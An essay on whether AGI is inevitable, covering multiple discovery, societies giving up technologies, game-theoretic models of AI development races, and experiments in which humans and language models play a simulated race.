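An average paper probably belongs in one of the top two rows, but more people work on ideas that look important. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. New Things Under the Sun suggests that 10% might be about right for an important paper. It concludes that the main lines of scientific research would survive the loss of any one researcher, but that smaller, more specialized lines might not.

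The discoveries that are easiest to miss are those whose importance nobody sees until later. AGI is not one of these, because several rich companies are openly trying to build it. But some of the ideas behind it may be easy to miss, as the transformer probably was.

Wars have provided a natural experiment. After 1914, scientists on each side of the First World War cited the other side's papers 85% less than before, and the two sides' research topics diverged further every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years. A Soviet mathematician could help because Soviet researchers had worked a lot on similar problems.

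Li, Lin and Wu (2025) come closer to Merton's view in *Is Science Inevitable?*. They studied 12,564 influential papers that had displaced the older work they built on, and counted a multiple discovery whenever two or more displaced the same predecessor. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery or being independent. In one of their examples, a paper by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling and another by James Watson and Francis Crick displaced Linus Pauling's mistaken model of DNA in 1953. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data before they finished their model.

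Li and colleagues also found that a few problems attracted many successful papers and most attracted few. Merton had assumed a more even pattern, the Poisson distribution. Even under that assumption, people can often make the same discovery and still miss many others. If each idea had one successful discoverer on average, 37% of ideas would have none, 37% would have exactly one, and 26% would have two or more.

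### Do separate societies converge?

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztec and Spanish societies had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list features they shared, including irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials, the number zero and standing professional armies.

A few of these items are weaker than they look. The Maya invented a zero, but the Spanish learned theirs from the Arab world, which got it from India. Historians generally describe the Aztec army as commoners called up for each campaign, alongside an elite of career warriors. A bigger problem is that someone could list just as many differences, starting with iron, gunpowder and ocean-going ships. The list was also drawn up after the fact, so it fails the naming test. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas adds in *No True Scotland* that the claim becomes circular if only societies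 with monuments, roads and armies count as civilizations.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, replies to Barnett and colleagues. One of his main examples is the wheel, which people in Mesoamerica put on small figures but never on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts, since the largest animal they had domesticated was the dog. Drago answers that they could have used wheelbarrows. They could have, but Europeans had carts for thousands of years and hardly used wheelbarrows until about 1200.

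Wheels aren't always worth having, either. In *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975), the historian Richard Bulliet showed that much of the Middle East gave up carts for centuries because camels carried goods more cheaply. In Mexico, carts spread soon after the Spanish brought oxen and mules. The wheel is therefore a poor example of separate societies converging. It better illustrates people adopting what pays where they live, which determinists could accept.

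Useful inventions do not always appear soon after they become possible. The flying shuttle lets a weaver send the thread across a loom much faster, and it needs little more than wood and string. Yet people had been weaving for about five thousand years before anyone introduced it in 1733, as Maas notes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022).

### Can people give up a powerful technology?

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held back some technologies, but say those technologies offered no great advantage. They put nuclear power in this group, because a country without reactors can burn coal or gas. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Germany could do this because it had substitutes, as determinists would expect. But the two countries are neighbours with similar wealth, so their different choices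 also show how much governments can decide when substitutes exist.

Drago prefers the example of renewable energy. For decades, solar panels were too expensive for most uses, and governments subsidized them until solar power could compete with fossil fuels. Drago says renewables produce close to half of electricity, although the worldwide share in 2024 was closer to a third. Solar power might have become cheap eventually without subsidies, but probably much later.

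The Moon programme is a more extreme case, because there was no market demand for it. Americans landed in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. NASA's share of federal spending then fell from over 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. A government can evidently bring a technology forward by decades, but people may stop using it when nobody has a reason to keep paying for it. Drago adds that the programme gave makers of integrated circuits an early market. Determinists can reply that Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce had already invented them independently by 1959, though that still leaves Drago able to credit the programme with some of their early growth.

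Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the real test, since nothing else is as powerful. Nine countries have them. But in 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and Maas reports that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes they undertook or considered. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

Restraint was therefore more common than the determinist account suggests, though it was often easier than it looks. West Germany, for example, could rely on American nuclear weapons. Most governments' restraint made nuclear war less likely, but nine countries still have the weapons, and preventing AGI altogether would require that nobody build it.

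Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the most awkward example. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a team in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about a generation. It was also dangerous, since Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Cloning is therefore weak evidence about AI, which can bring benefits within months.

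Drago objects that such replies make the theory impossible to refute, because they count a technology as decisive if people build it and not otherwise. To avoid this, the theory's defenders would have to decide which technologies are decisive before anyone knows whether they were built.

Maas lists several technologies that had powerful supporters but never came into use. The United States abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft, and several countries gave up radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. A determinist can answer that missiles and ordinary bombers did the same jobs better, which is probably true of the aircraft. But Maas warns that people tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and forget that its supporters once thought it inevitable. A fair test would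 start with old forecasts of which technologies would prove decisive, and count how many of them were built.

### Selection among societies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe explained in 2015 how determinism could be true on a large scale even though individuals make real choices. He later joined Google DeepMind, and discussed the idea in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Dafoe responds to the saying that an invention only opens a door by arguing that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

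Suppose several countries learn of a new technology, and one uses it to become richer or stronger. The others can ignore it for a while, but eventually they must adopt it or lose resources to the country that did. This is market selection with countries in place of firms. It can happen without a goal, and most people involved may dislike the result.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603. According to Dafoe, they brought gunmakers under central control and let the technology die out. Historians have since qualified this story. David Howell, for example, found that farmers in Tokugawa Japan owned large numbers of guns, mostly to scare animals away from crops. Japanese armies still fell behind Europe's in weaponry, but this hardly mattered for two centuries, because Japan was an island at peace. Then in 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and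 modern cannon to demand trade. Within 15 years the old regime had fallen, and its successors began copying Western industry.

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, offer broader evidence. They argue that countries adopt technology faster when competition between states is stronger, because their leaders want to avoid attack or coercion.

The mechanism works only if rivals can hurt those who abstain. The Amish have rejected much modern technology for generations, but they live in a country whose army protects them. The advantage must also be large. If a technology raises a country's annual growth from 2% to 3%, after fifty years its economy will have grown only about 60% relative to that of a rival still growing at 2%. If the technology raises growth to 20%, the economy will have grown fivefold relative to the rival's after ten years. Finally, the rivals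 must be unable to enforce a common rule. If countries all agreed to do without a technology and could catch cheats, none would be selected against for abstaining.

AI partly meets these conditions. The United States and China are serious rivals, and so are the leading AI companies. But a nuclear-armed country that falls behind is much harder to bully than Japan was in 1853, at least until someone finds a way to disable its weapons. AI's measured effect on productivity was still small in late 2026, although full automation might raise growth enormously. Narrow systems might provide much of the military and economic benefit without AGI. An AGI that its owners couldn't control might give them no advantage, in which case selection would favor their rivals, if any survived.

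Maas is not very hopeful about restraint. Governments found it easier to drop a technology when it needed many years of work with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the research, or when the public hated the idea. AI companies can sell each new model, and no single institution controls them all.

### Four claims about AGI

People who call AGI inevitable may mean that it is possible, that someone will build it, that it will arrive around a certain date, or that it will take a certain form. The evidence on multiple invention bears on these claims very differently.

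One reason to think AGI is possible is that the human brain is a physical object that does intellectual work, so some arrangement of matter can do it. The fact that many groups are independently trying to build AGI is no evidence that it is possible. Inventors in many countries independently tried to build perpetual motion machines, and all of them failed.

The evidence supports the claim that someone will build AGI if people remain free to try. When many groups are pursuing something that looks valuable, stopping one of them rarely changes the outcome. An engineer who turns down a job at Mechanize probably won't prevent automation. Hall and Héroult's simultaneous discovery shows that aluminium smelting didn't depend on either man. But both were free to experiment, so their case isn't evidence about what would have happened if every government had banned the work. Barnett and colleagues need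 the history of bans and treaties to show that AGI would be built despite a ban, and that history is mixed.

Believing the claim can also help make it true. Drago suspects that Mechanize tells engineers automation is inevitable because it needs to hire them, and compares this to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. The comparison is a little unfair, since someone can consistently think an event is certain and want it sooner, though this makes sense only if its date isn't fixed. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who write that when influential people believe technology drives history, the belief "has real consequences".

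When an AI advance happens depends heavily on computing power. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Dafoe similarly thinks that AI breakthroughs have a natural window, which opens once the computing is affordable. Long after that, the computing is so cheap that some student will discover the idea by chance.

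This argument also implies that delay might work, at least early on. Suppose that training an AGI would cost $10 billion today and that the price of computing halves every two years. For now only a few companies and governments could afford it, and inspectors could watch them all. After twenty years it would cost about $10 million, and thousands of organisations could try. A ban would therefore be easiest to enforce at the start and would get harder every year, unless governments also slowed the improvement of chips.

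Even an imperfectly enforced ban could delay AGI substantially. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone builds AGI, it becomes more likely than not within seven years. If rules cut the chance to 2%, that takes about 34 years. A determinist could call AGI inevitable in both cases, since someone would almost certainly build it eventually, but under the rules a child born today would probably reach adulthood before it was built.

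Multiple invention gives determinists the least support on what form AGI will take, because the branches of science vary most with who works on them. But Barnett and colleagues argue on economic grounds that machines that replace workers will beat tools that assist them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner, they reason, can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Drago expects people to pay a great deal for tools that keep them employable, but fears that this market will shrink if too many of them lose their incomes first.

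Neither argument settles which safeguards such machines will have or who will control them. Dafoe gives the example of the seat belt, which people could have invented before the car. American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, more than eighty years after Karl Benz built his first car, though nothing in physics required that order. Dafoe cautions that steering technology this way is difficult, because someone has to spot two workable paths before others do and predict where each will lead. The prediction was easy for seat belts because people already knew what happened to passengers in a crash.

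## When does competition force AI developers to keep racing?

Even people who want AI development to slow down often think it is too risky for anyone to slow down first. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this remark and argues against it.

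Aschenbrenner's worry is justified as long as each developer has a reason to keep racing while the others do. Whether developers have such a reason depends on what they would gain by winning, what they would lose in a catastrophe, and how much they know about each other.

### An early model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams that each choose a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works. $e$ measures enmity, so a team with $e=1$ thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

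Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\epsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to the team, so it gains $se\epsilon/\mu$. But it would have won anyway in one case out of $n$, and its AI is now riskier in those cases, which costs it $\epsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

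$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full care and the risk disappears.

The two teams gain nothing from the risks they take. Each wins half the time when both have a safety level of one half, and would win just as often if both took full care.

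Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If each of the two teams knows only its own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. The chance is also 67% if both teams' capabilities are public, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

These teams choose once and cannot react to each other. They also cannot stop, since one of them always builds the AI. Later models let teams react to each other and choose to stop.

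### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. A promise to hold back is therefore worthless unless someone enforces it. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but may each chase a hare if they doubt the others. The sides in a stag hunt need enforcement less than they need assurance that the other will hold back.

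*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* works out which game two AI developers are playing. The first to build a superhuman AI gets a prize $W$, and the other loses the same amount. But the AI has probability $q$ of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses $|D|$. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. If neither builds, both get zero.

A developer who builds alone expects $(1-q)W-q|D|$. This is better than mutual restraint only if it is above zero, which means that

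$$q<\frac{W}{W+|D|}$$

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and if the two are equally large it is 50%. The table shows one developer's expected payoff on either side of the 10% threshold, with $W=1$ and $|D|=9$:

| What happens | Catastrophe risk of 5% | Catastrophe risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
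| Only this developer builds | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, each developer does better by building whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a developer wants to build only if the rival will, so the game is a stag hunt. Both could hold back, but both could also race because each fears the other will, with an expected loss of 1.80 each.

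Knowing that the game is a stag hunt doesn't tell us how much assurance each side needs. A developer should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is at least

$$\frac{(1-q)W}{q|D|}$$

If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, a developer needs to be at least 44% sure that its rival will hold back before holding back is its better choice too. At a risk of 11%, just above the 10% threshold, it needs to be 90% sure. The developer needs more assurance if losing to the rival is worse. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the 44% would rise to 62%. The threshold would stay at 10%, because the developer doesn't lose in either of the outcomes used to calculate it.

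The derivation assumes that nobody else will build the AI, that only the first AI can cause a catastrophe, and that both developers agree about the risk. Disagreement alone can start a race if one developer is optimistic enough. For example, if one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will build regardless, and the second will then prefer to build too.

Changing the assumption about who can cause a catastrophe has the opposite effect. Suppose each developer's AI has an independent 20% chance of causing one. If both developers build, the risk is 36% and each expects a payoff of −3.24. A developer who holds back while the rival races expects −2.60, which is now better than racing too.

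*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion by scoring countries on relative power. Country $i$'s security is its own AI capability minus $\psi$ times its rival's:

$$U_i=m_i-\psi\,m_j$$

Slowing down to improve safety always lowers a country's own score, so both countries race. But the formula omits catastrophe, so it cannot show that countries would race if they took the danger seriously. If $\psi$ is below 1, both countries score higher when both race, so there is no dilemma unless they also care about safety.

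These models are similar philosophically but differ greatly in practice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse, but adding an existential risk that builds up over time can create conditions for cooperation.

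Racing is also less tempting if speed has little effect on who wins. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that races while its equally capable rival pauses cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.85. Racing raises its chance of winning from 50% to only 54% if technological uncertainty is high ($\sigma=1$), but to 82% if uncertainty is low ($\sigma=0.1$).

### How far will two rivals go?

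Real developers can watch each other as they build and stop at different points, rather than choosing once whether to build. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each improve their technology at a steady speed until they stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology level and fall with its rival's. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, and its risk depends on the technology level of the more advanced firm. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

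Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is deciding whether to continue for another week. If that week would raise its profits by 2% for good and carries a 1% risk of losing everything, it should continue. In general, a firm whose rival has stopped continues as long as

$$\frac{\partial \ln \pi(a,b)}{\partial a}>\lambda(a)$$

where $\pi$ is its profit, $a$ is its own technology level, $b$ is its rival's, and $\lambda$ is the hazard, the rate at which disaster risk accrues.

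As an example, let two firms divide a market of fixed size, so that a firm at level $a$ gets a share of

$$\frac{e^a}{e^a+e^b}$$

Both firms start at level zero and gain one level a year, and the hazard at level $t$ is $0.05t$. In this case, the left side of the stopping condition is the rival's share of the market, so a firm continues until the hazard exceeds that share.

If the rival stays at level zero, its share shrinks quickly as the firm advances. The firm stops near level 2.1, when the rival has about 11% of the market. If the rival keeps up, its share stays at one half, and the hazard doesn't reach one half until level 10.

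Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if firms can see each other stop, the more advanced firm always ends up between these two limits. It goes at least as far as 2.1 because a more advanced rival has more of the market left to take. It goes no further than 10 because, at that point, either firm would stop if the other did, so each knows it can end the danger by stopping first.

Competition between the two limits can be very costly:

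| Level at which the leading firm stops | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 2.1 | 11% |
| 4.5 | 40% |
| 10 | 92% |

The market never grows in this example, so the firms could have stopped at zero and each kept half of it, with no risk. A single owner of both firms would stop at zero.

Level 10 is an upper limit, and the firms may stop before reaching it. If both were heading there, a reasonably patient firm would do better to stop at 9, and its rival would then stop at about 9.2. The first firm would keep 46% of the market instead of 50%, but its chance of avoiding disaster from that point on would rise from 62% to 93%. If the firms are very patient and both expect a particular one to stop first, that firm stops near 3.2 and the other near 4.5. But each would rather stop second, so without a shared expectation about who stops first, they may go much closer to level 10.

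### Slow detection and distrust

A firm can safely stop first only if its rival soon finds out. Fudenberg and Koh study this with a second example, in which a firm's profits grow at a rate $\alpha$ as it advances and shrink at a rate $\beta$ as its rival advances. The hazard is constant and greater than $\alpha$, so both firms would stop at once if they could see each other do it. If news of a stop takes a random time to arrive, racing forever is also an equilibrium whenever the average delay is longer than

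$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha}$$

where $r$ is the rate at which firms discount later profits.

We measure time in years and set $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$ and $r=0.1$. With a hazard of 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year, the longest safe monitoring delay is 15 years. With a hazard of 0.55, or a 42% chance, it is 6 years. Monitoring can be slower when the technology is more dangerous, because the firms have more to gain from ending the race.

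Faster monitoring rules out an endless race in this example, but it doesn't make the firms stop immediately. The firm that stops second gains a little on its rival before it learns that the rival has stopped, so each waits for the other to stop first. Faster monitoring reduces this advantage and shortens the wait.

This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because the information is different. Their finding concerns knowing that a rival is close behind, which encourages a team to cut corners, while here a firm can stop because it knows its rival has stopped.

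Monitoring doesn't help much if a firm thinks its rival would ignore what it saw. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add the possibility that a rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. With a hazard of 1 and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on the chance each firm gives to its rival being rational:

- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is an endless race.
- Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever.
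- Above about 17%, an endless race between rational firms becomes less likely. At 50%, its probability is at most about 4%.

These firms need very little trust in each other to stop racing, because continuing is so dangerous. With a hazard of 0.55, they race forever in every equilibrium unless each firm thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to be rational.

Within a narrow range of low trust, a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none. Suppose the hazard is 1 and each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of the rival's actions takes three years on average to arrive, the firms can agree to stop on a particular day. If it takes one year, the agreement breaks down, because each firm now loses little by waiting to see whether the other really stops. If it takes only a few months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and cooperation is possible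 again.

All these results assume that the danger ends when development does. If the finished technology stays dangerous, stopping only prevents the risk from growing. The firm should then compare its gain with

$$\frac{\lambda'(t)}{r+\lambda(t)}$$

where $\lambda'(t)$ is how fast the hazard is rising. In the market-share example, with $r=0.1$, this is about 8% at level 10, far below the 50% gain from going further. The firms that would have stopped there now continue. They already face so much danger that they have little future left to protect.

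### Pausing until safety catches up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) change two features of the earlier model. Firms can restart after a pause, and a safety threshold rises steadily as researchers learn more. The firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one is above the threshold, even during a pause. They can avoid all risk by "pacing", which means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

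Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race, and safety advances at half their racing speed. Pacing then gives them growth of 10% a year. If the hazard from racing is constant, both prefer pacing when that hazard exceeds 10% a year, because they give up 10 points of growth to avoid it.

A firm that paces alone may lose ground, so two firms may race even if both would prefer joint pacing. At low hazards, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. At intermediate hazards, either outcome is possible. The equilibrium in which both firms always race disappears only at high hazards. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing, but a race is sometimes still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms.

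The ability to resume racing helps sustain pacing, because each firm knows that if it cheats, its rival can race again. This threat is weaker if firms can hide their best models. A firm that keeps its progress secret until release can build a lead before its rival responds, and a longer delay makes cheating more tempting.

### Does it help to have fewer competitors?

Dividing a race among more firms can make it more dangerous, even though economists usually expect competition to benefit customers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, which raises the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives.

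The $1/n$ in Armstrong and colleagues' calculation suggests why. A team's caution makes its AI safer only if the team wins, which happens half the time with two equal teams but only a tenth of the time with ten.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain from achieving it. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of them work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had left the market, so it "may as well participate". The table of payoffs above contains a similar case, in which the catastrophe risk is 20% and a developer loses 1.80 on average by racing against a rival and 2.60 by dropping out.

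The critical size also matters for policies that limit computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms can do more safety work. Limiting their computing power might therefore delay AGI but make it riskier.

A firm in this model can also benefit from making a convincing commitment to move slowly, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry and may slow down too. A public project that puts safety first can have a similar effect. Companies also have a selfish reason to support regulation, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure on each of them.

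Mergers have drawbacks that the model doesn't fully capture. A company with few rivals can charge more, and one that controlled AGI alone might become too powerful for any government to restrain. Weak competition also doesn't guarantee caution. In the market-share example, a firm whose rival was stuck at zero still accepted an 11% chance of disaster.

Competition can slow companies down. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it privately first. If a released product proves unsafe, its maker can withdraw it. Being first brings a larger share of the market, which encourages early release. But a firm can also wait and learn from its rival's mistakes, especially if their products are so similar that a fault in one probably means a fault in both.

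Which effect is stronger depends on how likely the products are to be unsafe. As that probability rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late, compared with what would maximize their joint profits. At still higher probabilities, neither releases early, with or without competition. In some cases, a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to do so, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the "fear of missing out". Their model suits faulty products better than catastrophes, because nobody can withdraw an AI after it has killed everyone.

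### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the most pessimistic argument, that no catastrophe is bad enough to deter a race. The first developer to deploy AGI pays a cost $I$ and becomes the leader. With probability $\pi$ the AGI is safe and worth $V$, of which the follower gets a share $S$. Otherwise, both suffer a loss $D$. Their expected payoffs are

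$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

$$F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected loss from catastrophe, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following.

Suppose that AGI costs $80 billion to deploy, is worth $300 billion and has an 80% chance of being safe. The leader gets all of that value, and a catastrophe would cost each side $2 trillion. The leader expects to lose $240 billion and the follower $400 billion, so each would rather lead. If a catastrophe cost each side $4 trillion instead, the leader would expect to lose $640 billion and the follower $800 billion, so the leader would still be $160 billion better off.

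With the original numbers, leading beats following whenever AGI is worth more than $100 billion, but leading is profitable only if AGI is worth more than $600 billion. Between these values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", developers race at an expected loss. A worse catastrophe widens this region. Doubling the catastrophe's cost raises the upper limit to $1.1 trillion and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

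The algebra is correct, but it leaves out the case in which both developers wait and neither loses anything. A developer that expects its rival to wait should compare a loss of $240 billion from deploying with zero from waiting, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. The game is a stag hunt, and Tan's result describes only the case in which each side expects the other to race.

In an earlier model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas in the current race each side can assume the other is accelerating. That may be true of developers today, but better monitoring or a treaty could change what they expect of each other.

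Tan accepts part of this point. If monitoring shows that a rival won't be able to deploy AGI for years, the leader can afford to wait. But evidence that the rival is almost ready could set off a last-minute sprint. Tan's model differs from *Racing to Ruin* mainly in whether firms have time to respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that sees its rival stop has time to stop as well, whereas in Tan's model one deployment ends the game. Which model fits better depends on whether a decisive AGI would arrive in one step or through a series of improvements that rivals could see.

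Developers who think they are more careful than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. Suppose a developer puts its own chance of building a safe AGI at 80% and its rival's at 70%. With $D$ at $2 trillion, that 10-point difference adds $200 billion to the advantage of going first, and a worse catastrophe would add more. Both developers may reason this way, although they can't both be the more careful one.

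Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the leader alone liable for deploying an unsafe AGI. The leader would put down a deposit and forfeit it if it deployed without a safety certificate. Eliminating the suicide region would take a deposit of twice $D$, or $4 trillion in the example, which no company could pay, but a smaller deposit would still shrink the region. The other is to share the prize. In the example, the region disappears if the follower gets about 45% of the value of a safe AGI.

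Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary broker as a remedy that doesn't need a world government. The broker would help developers share data and computing power, charge them a fee and spend the money on safety research. Under Kapelko's assumptions, this eventually closes the suicide region, but only if the research improves safety much more than it speeds up AI. Otherwise, the broker would make the race worse.

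### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

In all these models, the goals belong to firms and countries. Two firms can race endlessly even though both would prefer to stop, and this doesn't require the market to have a goal of its own.

A company that says "if we don't build it, someone else will" is making a prediction about its rivals. If the prediction is right, and building a second AI adds no danger, racing may be the company's best choice in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. The prediction doesn't show that an agreement couldn't work, though people often use it to argue that. In a stag hunt, rivals who race today would stop if each could be confident that the others would. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would still want to cheat, but quick detection and a believable threat to resume racing might deter them.

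Quick detection may not remain possible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between two countries that can deter cheating only for a limited time. Verified safety research extends that time. If computing keeps getting cheaper, inspectors will also have more and more organizations to watch, and two countries that trust each other completely might still have to worry about a third.

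## How have people and AI companies behaved in such races?

The models describe what rational developers would do, but real people may be more trusting or more reckless. In 2026, researchers published an experiment in which volunteers played a simplified AI race. That same year, leading AI companies paused some of their own work, which many people had thought would be impossible under competition.

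### A race between volunteers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine. The leader at the end won a prize of 100 points, and players who tied split it.

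A winner could still lose everything. The chance of this was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. Players who tied ran the same risk, but a player who lost the race ran none. In a race of average length, a player who stuck to one kind of move could expect these points:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival |
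|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the race does them no harm. At 60% and 90%, the table describes a stag hunt, because being careful is best if the rival is careful too. But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves. Against a rival who never took risks, one unsafe move in nine was enough to win, and it carried only a 10% chance of losing everything even when the maximum risk was 90%.

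Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's attitude to gambling would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Unsafe moves were about equally common at 60% and 90%, and somewhat more common at 10%, a level the researchers added later. A single unsafe move had only a small downside, which may help explain why people played so similarly at 60% and 90%.

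The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that a player's odds of making an unsafe move were more than twice as high if their rival had just made one. This fits many earlier experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which players often copy their partner's last move. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others, and an analysis that allowed for this found a weaker link, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

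The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter. In another version, the link could easily have been due to chance. The pattern disappeared among players who had just taken a risk themselves.

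Players who fell behind also had a reason other than fear to make unsafe moves. Losers ran no risk, so someone far behind could collect the extra points for those moves with almost nothing to lose. A company losing the race to AGI has no such protection if its own system, or a rival's, causes a catastrophe.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play this game. People had chosen unsafe moves 56% of the time in the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and Claude Opus 5 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human rate at 54%, and three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

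People and models could behave differently even when their averages were similar. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on who was ahead. People also varied far more from one another than separate runs of most models did.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it made unsafe moves 6% of the time if the instructions described its company's executive as risk-averse and 63% of the time if they described the executive as risk-seeking. So these rates don't measure how cautious a model is in general, let alone how cautious its developer is.

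It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A company that asked a language model whether to match a rival's shortcut might therefore get confident advice based on a misunderstanding of the race.

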